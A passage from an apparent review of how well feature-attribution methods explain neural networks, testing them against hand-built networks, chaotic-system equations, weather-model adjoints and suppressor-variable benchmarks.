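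In another test, a switch changes the weight of an input from one non-zero value to another. The table lists the mean squared errors for both tests, averaged over five trials.

| Method | Cancelling inputs, hand-built | Cancelling inputs, trained | Interacting inputs, hand-built | Interacting inputs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
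| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| Network's own prediction error | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.032 |

Across the collection, the methods usually did worse on trained networks than on hand-built ones, as expected if the trained networks had not quite learned the rules. On the cancelling inputs, however, Integrated Gradients had about three times as much error on the hand-built network as on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so the slopes rarely all vanish at once.

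The researchers know what a hand-built network computes, but they still have to choose a reference. For the cancelling inputs, Lee and colleagues remove the switch first and then $x$. In the opposite order, removing $x$ changes nothing because the switch has already cancelled it, and removing the switch then changes nothing either. Both inputs would get zero, and Integrated Gradients would be exactly right. For the interacting inputs, the researchers use this opposite order, and Integrated Gradients scores perfectly. Shapley values average over both orders, so they can't fully match either reference. The contrast between these methods on the hand-built networks therefore depends largely on the order the researchers choose, which the networks don't determine.

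The collection is more reliable where every reasonable reference agrees. One test includes inputs that can't affect the predicted probabilities, so any nonzero score for them is an error. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its value at the baseline, had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-built network, while the other methods had none. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library that applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. After they corrected it, the error fell to zero. On the trained network, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so testing only trained networks would not have revealed the mistake.

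### Image classifiers built from logic gates

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a whole CNN by hand. Its first filters detect small pixel patterns. Later layers combine the detections with logical operations, using a ReLU activation that they also cap at 1. For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the operations are

$$A \text{ AND } B = \text{ReLU}(A + B - 1), \qquad A \text{ OR } B = \min(1, A + B), \qquad \text{NOT } A = 1 - A.$$

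The researchers stacked these to define larger patterns, called concepts, and then classes such as "exactly one of these two positions contains the concept". The network makes no classification errors on its test images.

The ground-truth explanation is computed by tracing influence backwards from the output. An AND passes its full influence to both inputs, while an OR divides it among the active inputs. At the bottom, the result is multiplied by the detector's weights and, for concepts that support the class, also by the pixel values.

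The researchers then ran 14 explanation methods and scored them from 0 to 1, taking signs into account. Integrated Gradients scored 0.94, Input×Gradient 0.90, Smooth Gradient 0.67, occlusion 0.61 and KernelSHAP 0.44. The first two had an advantage because the reference multiplies weights by pixel values, much as Input×Gradient does. They also point out that darkening the image, as Integrated Gradients does with a black baseline, suits classes that depend on a concept being present. Passing full influence through an AND is also a convention; Shapley values would instead give each of the two inputs one half.

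Some failures don't depend on these details. One class required a concept to be missing from certain positions, and none of the methods fully showed that this absence was why the image belonged to the class. An inactive detector typically has a slope of zero, so methods that follow slopes have nothing to pass back. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, highlighted every copy of a concept, including copies in positions the network ignored. A similar error in geoscience would be highlighting every storm on a map when the forecast depends on only one.

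*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition in August 2026, extended the approach to a hand-built vision transformer. Explanation methods again highlighted irrelevant copies of a concept and failed to explain absences. They also explained nonlinear relationships incorrectly, and their accuracy differed between pixels that raised the output and pixels that lowered it.

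### Do hand-set weights resemble trained ones?

The hand-built CNN has a separate filter for each pattern and a separate neuron for each logical step. Training doesn't require this separation, so several patterns may share a neuron in a trained network. In 2023, Brandt and colleagues acknowledged that they had made their network less realistic so that its correct explanation would be known. They added some weights that cancel one another to make it more like a trained network, but this imitates only one of the ways a trained network can be messy.

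The paired tests by Lee and colleagues are the best evidence here, and they suggest that the difference between hand-built and trained networks matters. For a rule based on a logical OR, Input×Gradient had an error of 3.287 on the hand-built network and 0.066 on the trained one. For a rule in which a value of zero carries information, the errors were 11.9 and 0.95. The hand-built networks probably switch more abruptly, which makes the slope at a single point a poor guide to the overall effect. The ranking of methods can also change. On the cancelling inputs, sampled Shapley values clearly beat Integrated Gradients on the hand-built network, but the two were about equal on the trained one.

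An error on a hand-built network still counts if every reasonable reference would treat it as one, and it can reveal a software bug or a failure to account for missing features. But a method's average score on such networks poorly predicts how well it will explain a trained climate model. Hand-built networks also avoid the problem of correlated inputs. For the rule $y = x_1$, the designer sets the weight on $x_2$ to zero, whereas a network trained on sea surface temperatures may have divided the weight among a dozen neighbouring grid points.

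## Can physical equations supply the correct explanation?

The additive temperature rule has no interactions between inputs, and the hand-built networks have interactions but need a convention to divide the credit. Physical equations seem like a better source of correct explanations because they already specify how the inputs combine. Researchers have used them to derive reference explanations for a small chaotic system and for full weather models. The equations work well for sensitivity because they determine how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. They work less well for attribution, since even a perfectly known equation may not determine how to divide credit among the inputs.

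### One equation, several attributions

Take the rule

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2\, x_2$$

at the point $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. The drag on a moving object has this form, with $x_1$ as its speed and $x_2$ as the density of the air. At the baseline $(0, 0)$ the output is zero, so a complete method has to divide 1 between the two inputs.

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on this line, the slopes are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, which gives

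$$R_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad R_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input added contributes 0 because the other is still zero, and the second contributes 1, so each input gets 1/2.

In both answers, the credits add up to the output. The answers differ because Shapley values use only the outputs with each input at 0 or 1, where $x_1^2$ equals $x_1$, so they can't distinguish this rule from $x_1x_2$. Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between, where $x_1^2$ differs from $x_1$, and gives more credit to speed. The drag law gives no reason to prefer either answer.

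No pair of scores can fully describe the product. Occlusion's scores of 1 and 1 match the effect of removing either input alone, but they add up to 2, while removing both inputs lowers the product by only 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for individual feature scores that holds even for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that scores for whole groups can avoid the problem.

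### A chaotic system with three variables

Higgs, Jones and colleagues tested explanation methods on equations with interactions in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (August 2026). They used the Lorenz-63 system, which Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a drastic simplification of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z,$$

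with $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$ and $\beta = 8/3$. The products $xz$ and $xy$ are the interactions. Plotted in three dimensions, the states trace a shape like a butterfly. The system circles one wing for a while and then crosses to the other, and tiny differences in the starting values can change when it crosses.

A fully connected network with three hidden layers took the state at one time and forecast the state 0.25 time units (25 simulation steps) later. It was trained on part of a 200,000-step run and reached an $R^2$ of 0.9999 on a held-out part. The network has three inputs and three outputs, so each explanation consists of nine scores.

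The correct sensitivities come from the tangent-linear model, which describes how a small change in the starting state grows or shrinks during the forecast. To derive it, one differentiates the right-hand sides of the equations with respect to $x$, $y$ and $z$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -\sigma & \sigma & 0 \\ \rho - z & -1 & -x \\ y & x & -\beta \end{pmatrix}.$$

A small change $\delta$ in the state then evolves according to $d\delta/dt = A\delta$. Suppose the state is $(1, 1, 20)$ and $x$ rises by 0.1. The first column of $A$ is $(-10, 8, 1)$. Multiplying it by 0.1 and by a time step of 0.01 gives the change in $\delta$ over one step, $(-0.01, 0.008, 0.001)$. After that step, $x$ is higher by 0.09, $y$ by 0.008 and $z$ by 0.001. Repeating this for 25 steps, each time with the matrix for the new state, gives the effect on the forecast. Higgs and colleagues applied the same principle with a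 more accurate integration scheme. Doing this for all three inputs gives every correct slope without using the network.

The matrix also accounts for the network's small Gradient scores for $z$ between the two wings. In the equations, $z$ affects $y$ through the entry $-x$, which is close to zero there.

### Three references from the same slopes

The tangent-linear model provides a reference for Gradient but not for attribution methods, so the researchers also combined its slopes with the inputs in two ways. Let $T_i(x)$ be the correct slope of one output with respect to input $i$.

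| Reference | Score of input $i$ | Methods it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain slope | $T_i(x)$ | Gradient |
| Slope times input | $x_i\,T_i(x)$ | Input×Gradient, LRP |
| Slope averaged along a path | $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 T_i\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$ | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values |

Meteorologists have long used the plain slope. The two attribution references are new, and Higgs and colleagues avoid presenting them as established physical quantities.

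They compared seven methods with each reference at 500 states, using four measures. *Sign agreement* is the share of cases in which the method and reference have the same sign, excluding the quarter of reference values closest to zero. *Dominant-variable accuracy* is how often both give the same input the largest score; random guessing would match a third of the time. *Rank correlation* compares how the method and reference rank the three inputs. *Magnitude correlation* compares the absolute sizes of their scores across all states, inputs and outputs.

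Each group of methods did best against its own reference. Magnitude correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 against the matching reference (excluding the α1β0 rule of LRP) and 0.19 to 0.33 against a mismatched one. Integrated Gradients would have seemed to work badly if tested against plain slopes, because it measures something else.

Sign agreement separated the groups less clearly, with 0.90 to 1.00 for a matching reference and 0.65 to 0.76 for a mismatched one. The researchers say the mismatched values are high because the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each slope, so all three references share it. This can't be the whole reason, because two of the references multiply the slope by the input or its distance from the baseline, and $x$ and $y$ are negative about half the time, which reverses the sign. Consistent with this, the signed scores of Gradient and the Input×Gradient group were almost uncorrelated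 (−0.08 to 0.02), as on the temperature maps.

The α1β0 rule again gave different results from the other methods. Input×Gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with two other LRP rules but only 0.68 with α1β0, although that rule was applied in just one layer of the network.

### Accurate forecasts with wrong slopes

The agreement also varied across the butterfly. At each state, the researchers measured how much the pattern of a method's nine scores differed from the reference pattern, ignoring overall size. They related this error to how unevenly the equations stretch small differences between states. The stretching is most uneven in the corridor between the wings, where neighbouring states separate quickly.

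For six of the seven methods, the error against the matching reference fell as the stretching became more uneven (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80), while the network's forecast error rose (correlation of 0.23). The explanations therefore matched the equations worst on the calm wings, where the network's forecasts were most accurate.

This can happen in stable regions because small differences in the starting state soon stop mattering there. Suppose the correct slopes for two inputs in a stable region are both 0.1, and the network has learned 0.15 and 0.05. It treats the first input as three times as important as the second. But if both inputs increase by 0.1, the errors cancel, and if they move by the same amount in opposite directions, the forecast is off by only 0.01. In the unstable corridor, the correct slopes might both be 5. A network with slopes of 5.05 and 4.95 would make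 the same forecast errors there, but its explanation would be almost perfect.

Training penalises forecast errors, so it does little to make small slopes proportionally accurate. The shape of the data probably adds to the problem, because the states on each wing lie almost on a thin sheet. The training data therefore contain little information about what happens when a state moves off the sheet, and many different slopes in that direction fit equally well.

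Higgs and colleagues interpret the good agreement in the corridor as a sign that the network has learned the local dynamics there. The example suggests that the agreement could also reflect the size of the correct slopes, since the same absolute error looks smaller where those slopes are large. Under either interpretation, they are right that an accurate forecast is not evidence that the network has learned the right sensitivities. They add that nobody has yet tested whether operational weather models show the same gap between the accuracy of their forecasts and that of their sensitivities.

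### Does the reference only repeat the method?

Each reference uses the formula of a method it is supposed to test. For example, Input×Gradient multiplies the network's slope by the input, and its reference does the same with the correct slope. If the network had learned the Lorenz equations perfectly, Gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients would all match their references by construction.

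A high score therefore shows that the network has roughly the right slopes, but not that the formula is a good way to assign credit. A pointless method that multiplies each slope by the cube of the input could also get an excellent score if the reference were built from the same formula. The researchers acknowledge that they reuse the formulas, but stress that the references don't depend on the network, which is an advantage over tests that use the network's own behaviour. However, this independence only helps find faults in the network, not in the formula.

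The test is more informative about methods whose formulas differ from the reference, though it isn't always fair to them. The low score of α1β0 reflects its known loss of signs. But exact Shapley values are compared with a reference that averages slopes along a path, so in the drag example a correct Shapley value of 1/2 would count as an error against the path-based 2/3. The Lorenz system has so few variables that the researchers could have given Shapley values their own reference by calculating them directly from the equations. That would take eight forecasts for each state, one for every combination of current and baseline values.

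The baseline also remains a choice. The researchers used the system's average state, which lies between the wings, where the system doesn't go. When they moved the baseline to the far edge of the left wing, the Integrated Gradients scores fell almost to zero for states near it and were largest on the right wing. When they computed SHAP using real states close to the one they were explaining as the baseline, the result looked like Gradient's. The same equations are compatible with all these explanations, just as one temperature forecast had four different explanations in the earlier baseline study.

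### Sensitivities of a winter storm

For weather models, the main physical reference is the adjoint model. It contains the same slopes as the tangent-linear model but works backwards from one forecast quantity, such as the wind over a city, to every input at once. According to the Glossary of Meteorology's *Adjoint sensitivity* entry, multiplying these slopes by a small change in the starting conditions gives a first-order estimate of the change in that quantity. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the corresponding slopes for a neural network. The Gradient heatmap of an AI weather model can therefore be compared directly with the adjoint of a physical one.

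Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, made this comparison for cyclone Xynthia, which hit Europe in February 2010. Their AI model, SFNO, forecasts the global weather six hours ahead, so they ran it six times in a row for a 36-hour forecast. They calculated how the forecast kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay depended on the starting conditions. An earlier study had made the same calculation with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical model.

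In both models, the storm's strength depended on a filament of moist air about 40 km wide, inside an atmospheric river west of Portugal. More moisture in the filament, or less on either side of it, strengthened the winds. The models' patterns of sensitivity to temperature and north–south wind were also very similar. But the AI model's patterns were coarser, with weaker peaks, and it was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere that had no known physical connection to the surface winds.

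The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers describe the comparison as purely qualitative. The two models started from different estimates of the weather and used different grids and variables. SFNO depended most strongly on geopotential, which is closely related to the height of a pressure surface. COAMPS calculates geopotential from other variables instead of taking it as an input, so its adjoint has no corresponding heatmap.

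This difference also affects the other heatmaps, because a slope measures the effect of one input with all the others held fixed. Suppose each degree of warming raises wind energy by 6 units and always raises geopotential by 2 units. A model that takes only temperature has a slope of 6, while a model that takes both temperature and geopotential might have a slope of 2 for each, since $2 + 2 \times 2 = 6$. The two temperature heatmaps then differ by a factor of three, although both models respond correctly to any realistic warming.

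Baño-Medina and colleagues also changed the starting conditions in the direction of the heatmap and reran the AI forecast. The winds strengthened, and they weakened when the researchers reversed the change. For small changes, both results follow from the definition of a gradient, so they reveal little about physics. The comparison with COAMPS is more informative. Wind energy responded similarly in both models, but air pressure changed less in the AI model, which suggests that it hadn't fully learned how the variables depend on one another.

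*Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) has since reported correlations of at least 0.7 between AI and physical sensitivities in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, but it is hard to see how a network could reach it so often without learning something about how the atmosphere works.

They also used the AI model GraphCast to calculate sensitivities for a five-day forecast of Storm Pedro, which struck western Europe in February 2026. They consider such sensitivities valid to ten days or more. Physical adjoints can't confirm this, because they are accurate only while small changes grow linearly, which generally stops after a few days. The evidence at these ranges is again that the patterns look right to experts. For example, the sensitivities tilted upstream with height, as they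 do in adjoint studies of shorter forecasts.

### A disturbance that stays in place

*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) looked more closely at GraphCast and found a less favourable result. It compared GraphCast with the tangent-linear and adjoint versions of MPAS-A, a physical model. The comparison was motivated by weather centres' use of adjoints in 4D-Var, which adjusts the starting state of a forecast to minimise its distance from recent observations and from an earlier estimate of the state (Chrust and Massart, *Tangent Linear and Adjoint Models for Variational Data Assimilation*). If the adjoint gave the wrong slopes, it would push that adjustment in the wrong direction.

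Tian and colleagues first checked that they had calculated GraphCast's slopes correctly. For any small change $\delta$ and any weighting $\lambda$ of the outputs, a tangent-linear matrix $M$ and its transpose must satisfy

$$(M\delta)\cdot\lambda = \delta\cdot(M^{\mathsf T}\lambda).$$

The two sides agreed to 15 digits, so a mismatch with MPAS-A could come from what GraphCast had learned or from the reference, but not from a faulty gradient calculation.

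They then changed the west–east wind at a single point in the core of a jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. In both models, a wave-like disturbance spread downstream, though it differed in strength and in how far it travelled. A strong disturbance also remained at the original point in GraphCast, but not in MPAS-A. A jet of 60 metres per second carries air about 1,300 km in six hours, so most of the effect should have moved downstream.

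The backward calculation had the same flaw. GraphCast's temperature forecast at the chosen point depended on earlier upstream winds much as it did in MPAS-A. But it depended on earlier temperatures only at the point itself, and it was about ten times too sensitive to moisture. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for large-scale air motion with networks for processes such as cloud formation, showed more realistic upstream patterns. It also had noise at several heights, which the researchers attribute to the networks.

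One likely cause of the stationary signal is that GraphCast predicts a change and adds it to the current state. A disturbance in the input therefore passes straight to the output at the same point unless the network learns to cancel it. Training does little to teach the network to cancel a disturbance at a single point, because neighbouring points in real weather almost always change together. This would make the slope at one point unreliable even if the combined response to a realistic, broad disturbance were good.

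Such a difference in scale might reconcile these results with those of Doyle and Lloveras, who averaged the forecast error over a large region and many variables. But another test suggests that GraphCast's problem goes beyond isolated points. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested whether inserting correct temperatures or winds into four AI weather models made the other variables adjust as physical balances require. GraphCast was the clear outlier, and the insertion had an adverse effect at three of the four latitude bands sampled.

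MPAS-A's adjoint is an imperfect reference because it leaves out convection, radiation and other processes too small for its grid, whereas GraphCast's slopes include whatever it learned about them. Some of GraphCast's extra sensitivity to moisture may therefore be real, although Tian and colleagues chose some of their cases to limit this problem. The disturbance that stays in place is stronger evidence against GraphCast, because none of the missing processes would be expected to hold it there.

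### When the training data contain errors

With a real weather model, it is hard to tell how much of a mismatch comes from an imperfect adjoint. Shan, Steele-Dunne and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of the Jacobian of a DNN Observation Operator*, avoided this problem by generating their observations with a known model that converts soil moisture and leaf area into the radar signal a satellite would receive. They trained networks to make the same conversion and compared the networks' slopes with the known model's.

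The networks predicted the radar signal well and even improved estimates of surface soil moisture. But their slopes became physically implausible when the training inputs contained errors, or when the inputs included soil moisture from several depths. The second result is the familiar problem of correlated inputs. The first has a simple statistical explanation, at least in part. If the true slope is $b$ but the training input equals the true value plus independent noise, a straight-line fit finds

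$$b \times \frac{\text{variance of the true input}}{\text{variance of the true input} + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

If the noise in the input has a quarter of the true input's variance, the fitted slope is only 80% of the correct one. More data with the same noise won't correct the slope, because the smaller slope gives the best predictions from noisy inputs.

AI weather models such as SFNO learn from reanalyses, reconstructions of past weather that also contain errors. Shan and colleagues warn that models trained on such data may have inaccurate slopes that go unnoticed when people check only the predictions. A network's sensitivity can therefore be right for its forecasting task even if it is wrong for the physical system, so a difference between the network's sensitivity and an adjoint's isn't necessarily a failure of training.

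### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even a correctly computed attribution may not answer a scientist's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for this by examining whether someone who sees only an input's attribution can tell how the network would respond to a change in that input.

Suppose two functions of a single input, $f$ and $g$, both equal 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$. $f$ rises in a straight line to 1.9 at $x = 0.9$ and then continues with slope 1, while $g$ rises to 2.1 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls with slope −1. Both equal 2 at $x = 1$, so completeness requires an attribution of 2 for both. The attribution therefore can't show that a small increase in $x$ from 1 would raise $f$ but lower $g$.

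Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any attribution value and any two local behaviours, under three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that, for an additive function, each input's score depends only on its own term. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range of changes that the question is about.
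- The possible networks are flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

Suppose a scientist uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with the input. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the lowest chance of a correct answer over all the networks that rise in one specified way, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ the lowest chance over all that fall in another. The theorem states that

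$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives one half for each and already reaches this limit. The same holds for deciding whether the output depends on the input at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured treatment benefit. A value near zero doesn't show this, because positive and negative effects between the baseline and the input can cancel.

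The proof doesn't require interactions, so the theorem also applies to additive datasets. In the made-up temperature function from earlier, an anomaly of 1.5 had a correct contribution of 0.3 and a slope of −0.8. The warm water had raised the output, but further warming would lower it. The theorem shows that this difference between attribution and sensitivity limits what one can infer in general.

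This is a worst-case result, since $p_{\text{rise}}$ and $p_{\text{fall}}$ refer to the most misleading networks possible, which training may rarely produce. The researchers therefore also looked at averages. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

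They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tables of measurements and three collections of images. To find the right answers, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Gradient, Smooth Gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. These results show that the problem extends beyond contrived functions. The tests also favour local methods, because they measure the effects of small changes, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain a difference from a distant baseline.

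Despite the theorem, an attribution can correctly measure what it is defined to measure. In the example, the score of 2 is the amount by which the output exceeds its value at the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply to Gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is reliable for sufficiently small changes, or to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. More generally, a scientist who knows enough about the network to exclude functions like $g$ can learn something from the score. Physical equations could provide that knowledge, but only if the network has learned them both near the input and between the baseline and the input. Forecast accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that it has.

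The most direct solution is to change the inputs and run the network again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the scientist wants to detect a change of at least 0.01 in the output when an input may move by up to 0.05. By the researchers' formula, $n$ randomly chosen trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n,$$

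which is 92% for five trials. If ten inputs can change together, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90%. The number grows exponentially, and with the same scaling 20 inputs would need about 200 million. Testing every combination of 458 ocean grid points this way is out of the question, but warming a whole region by the same amount counts as changing one input and needs only a handful of runs.

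## Should an explanation show what the network uses or what is informative?

Changing an input and rerunning the network shows whether the output depends on that input. But the output can depend on an input that carries no information about the outcome by itself. Let the signal $s$ and the disturbance $d$ be independent, and let

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = s.$$

In a climate problem, $x_1$ could be a region's temperature, which contains both greenhouse warming and the effect of El Niño, and $x_2$ could measure the El Niño effect alone. Subtracting $x_2$ removes that effect, so $x_1 - x_2$ predicts the warming exactly.

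The second input, $x_2$, has no association with the outcome $y$, but the prediction is much worse without it. If $d$ has 16 times the variance of $s$, a linear prediction from $x_1$ alone explains at most 1/17 of the variance in $y$, or about 6%. With both inputs, the prediction is perfect. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

With $s = 1$ and $d = 4$, the inputs are 5 and 4. Input×Gradient gives them scores of $5 \times 1 = 5$ and $4 \times (-1) = -4$. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values give the same scores relative to a zero baseline, because the predictor is linear. Researchers disagree about whether the −4 is correct.

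### Credit only for informative inputs

Stefan Haufe's group, at the Technical University of Berlin and Germany's national metrology institute, considers the −4 a false alarm. The argument started in neuroimaging, where researchers trained linear models to predict something from brain activity and then read the weights as a map of the regions involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues objected that a region can have a large weight only because its noise helps to clean up the signal from another region. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen describe a model that detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one part of the brain and uses an unaffected part to measure noise.

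The 2014 remedy, called Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output:

$$a_i = \text{Cov}\big(x_i, \hat F(x)\big).$$

In the example, the output is $s$. If $s$ has variance 1, then $a_1 = \text{Cov}(s + d, s) = 1$ and $a_2 = \text{Cov}(d, s) = 0$, so the suppressor is assigned zero. Neuroscientists still use this calculation. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions.

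Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, propose a general requirement that an explanation method mark an input as important only if the input and the outcome are statistically dependent. In their example, the normal level of a physiological marker of a disease differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured value. A doctor who sees a high importance score for sex may then wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

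Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this requirement the statistical association property. They consider it necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, Shapley values and SHAP all violate it. Haufe and colleagues attribute this to researchers inventing algorithms first and looking for uses afterwards. They want researchers to find out what users need to know, define that mathematically, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers.

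Deletion tests don't detect the problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that removing or manipulating the suppressor makes predictions worse, so a method that gives it a high score looks faithful.

### Credit for whatever the network uses

One can also argue that the method looks faithful because it is faithful. If $x_1$ stays at 5 and $x_2$ falls from 4 to 0, the network's output rises from 1 to 5, so its output depends on $x_2$. Lee and colleagues and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues both build their references from the network's behaviour, and a reference built this way must include $x_2$.

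A widely used axiom for attribution methods leads to the same conclusion. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature, and the network's outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The points $(5, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ differ only in $x_2$ and have outputs of 1 and 5. No method can satisfy both this axiom and the statistical association property for this network. Completeness doesn't rule out either answer, since the scores $(1, 0)$ and $(5, -4)$ both add up to the output of 1.

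Which definition is useful depends on how the heatmap will be used. Suppose the sensor for $x_2$ breaks and reads 6 instead of 4. The output falls from 1 to −1, so whoever runs the forecast needs to know that the network relies on this sensor. But if the disturbance itself grows from 4 to 6, $x_1$ also rises by 2, to 7, and the output stays at 1. A large score for $x_2$ would mislead a scientist looking for variables that carry information about $y$.

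Some purposes require both kinds of information. An auditor may find that an explanation of a hiring model gives a high score to an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another input. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know everything the model uses, and conclude that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators. Wilming and colleagues also concede that knowing how a model depends on its inputs is useful for debugging.

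### When association misses a cause

Statistical association can also mislead, because a cause may have no association with its effect. For example, a reservoir's operators might release as much water each day as they expect to flow in. If the release is $d$ and the forecast error is $s$, the inflow is $s + d$, and the stored water changes by inflow minus release, which is $s$. If forecast errors are independent of the forecasts, the release has no association with the change in storage, even though closing the gates would fill the reservoir.

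The numbers are the same as in the El Niño example, but here a score of zero for $x_2$ would hide a real cause. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that effects can cancel in this way but consider such cases rather irrelevant in practice. They seem to dismiss them too quickly, because anything that people or natural feedbacks hold steady can produce such a cancellation, and geoscientists study many such systems.

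Data on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ can't distinguish the two situations. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, similarly conclude that identifying misleading scores requires causal knowledge about how the data arose. They show that Shapley values based on associations in the data can still credit a suppressor. In the example, let $s$ and $d$ be normally distributed with variance 1, and let $v(S)$ be the best prediction of $y$ from the inputs in $S$. At $(5, 4)$, $v$ is 2.5 for $x_1$ alone, 0 for $x_2$ alone, and 1 for both. The second input therefore adds 0 if it comes first and $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$ if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.75.

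$x_2$ gets a score because it becomes informative once $x_1$ is known. Martin and Haufe's alternative uses the causal structure to treat the other inputs as if someone had set them by hand. If someone set $x_1$ to 5, its value would no longer carry information about $s$, and there would be nothing to correct using $x_2$. However, the user has to supply the causal structure, which is often what a scientist hoped to learn from the heatmap.

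### A linear test with a planted distractor

Wilming and colleagues tested the association requirement on images of 8 × 8 pixels. A class-dependent signal pattern covered the upper left and lower left corners, and a class-independent distractor pattern covered the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner was a suppressor because a classifier could use it to remove the distractor from the upper left. All pixels also contained correlated noise.

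The researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost always right. They scored each heatmap by the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen non-signal pixel. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect heatmap gives 1.

LIME and two methods that shuffle one pixel at a time levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. LRP and the shuffling methods assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained no signal, than to the lower left, which contained only signal and noise.

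This shows that users who interpret such heatmaps as maps of the signal will make mistakes, but the methods may still have described the classifiers correctly, since the upper right corner was useful for classification. Pattern also had an advantage, because it calculates a covariance and the reference consists of the pixels that covary with the class. Methods tested against references built from their own formulas have a similar advantage. Wilming and colleagues point out that the covariance between each pixel and the class label would be enough for an optimal heatmap. Since that calculation doesn't involve a classifier, a top score can't establish that a method explains one.

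The single-image results raise the same concern. The heatmaps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution closely matched each method's average heatmap but barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these heatmaps.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear problems and neural networks. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. The network has to assign each image to one of two classes in one of four problems:

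- **Linear:** a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the same shapes in the same places, but multiplied with the background.
- **Moving shapes:** a smaller T or L in a random position, rotated by a multiple of 90°.
- **XOR:** both shapes in every image, with the class depending on whether they have the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background) or opposite signs.

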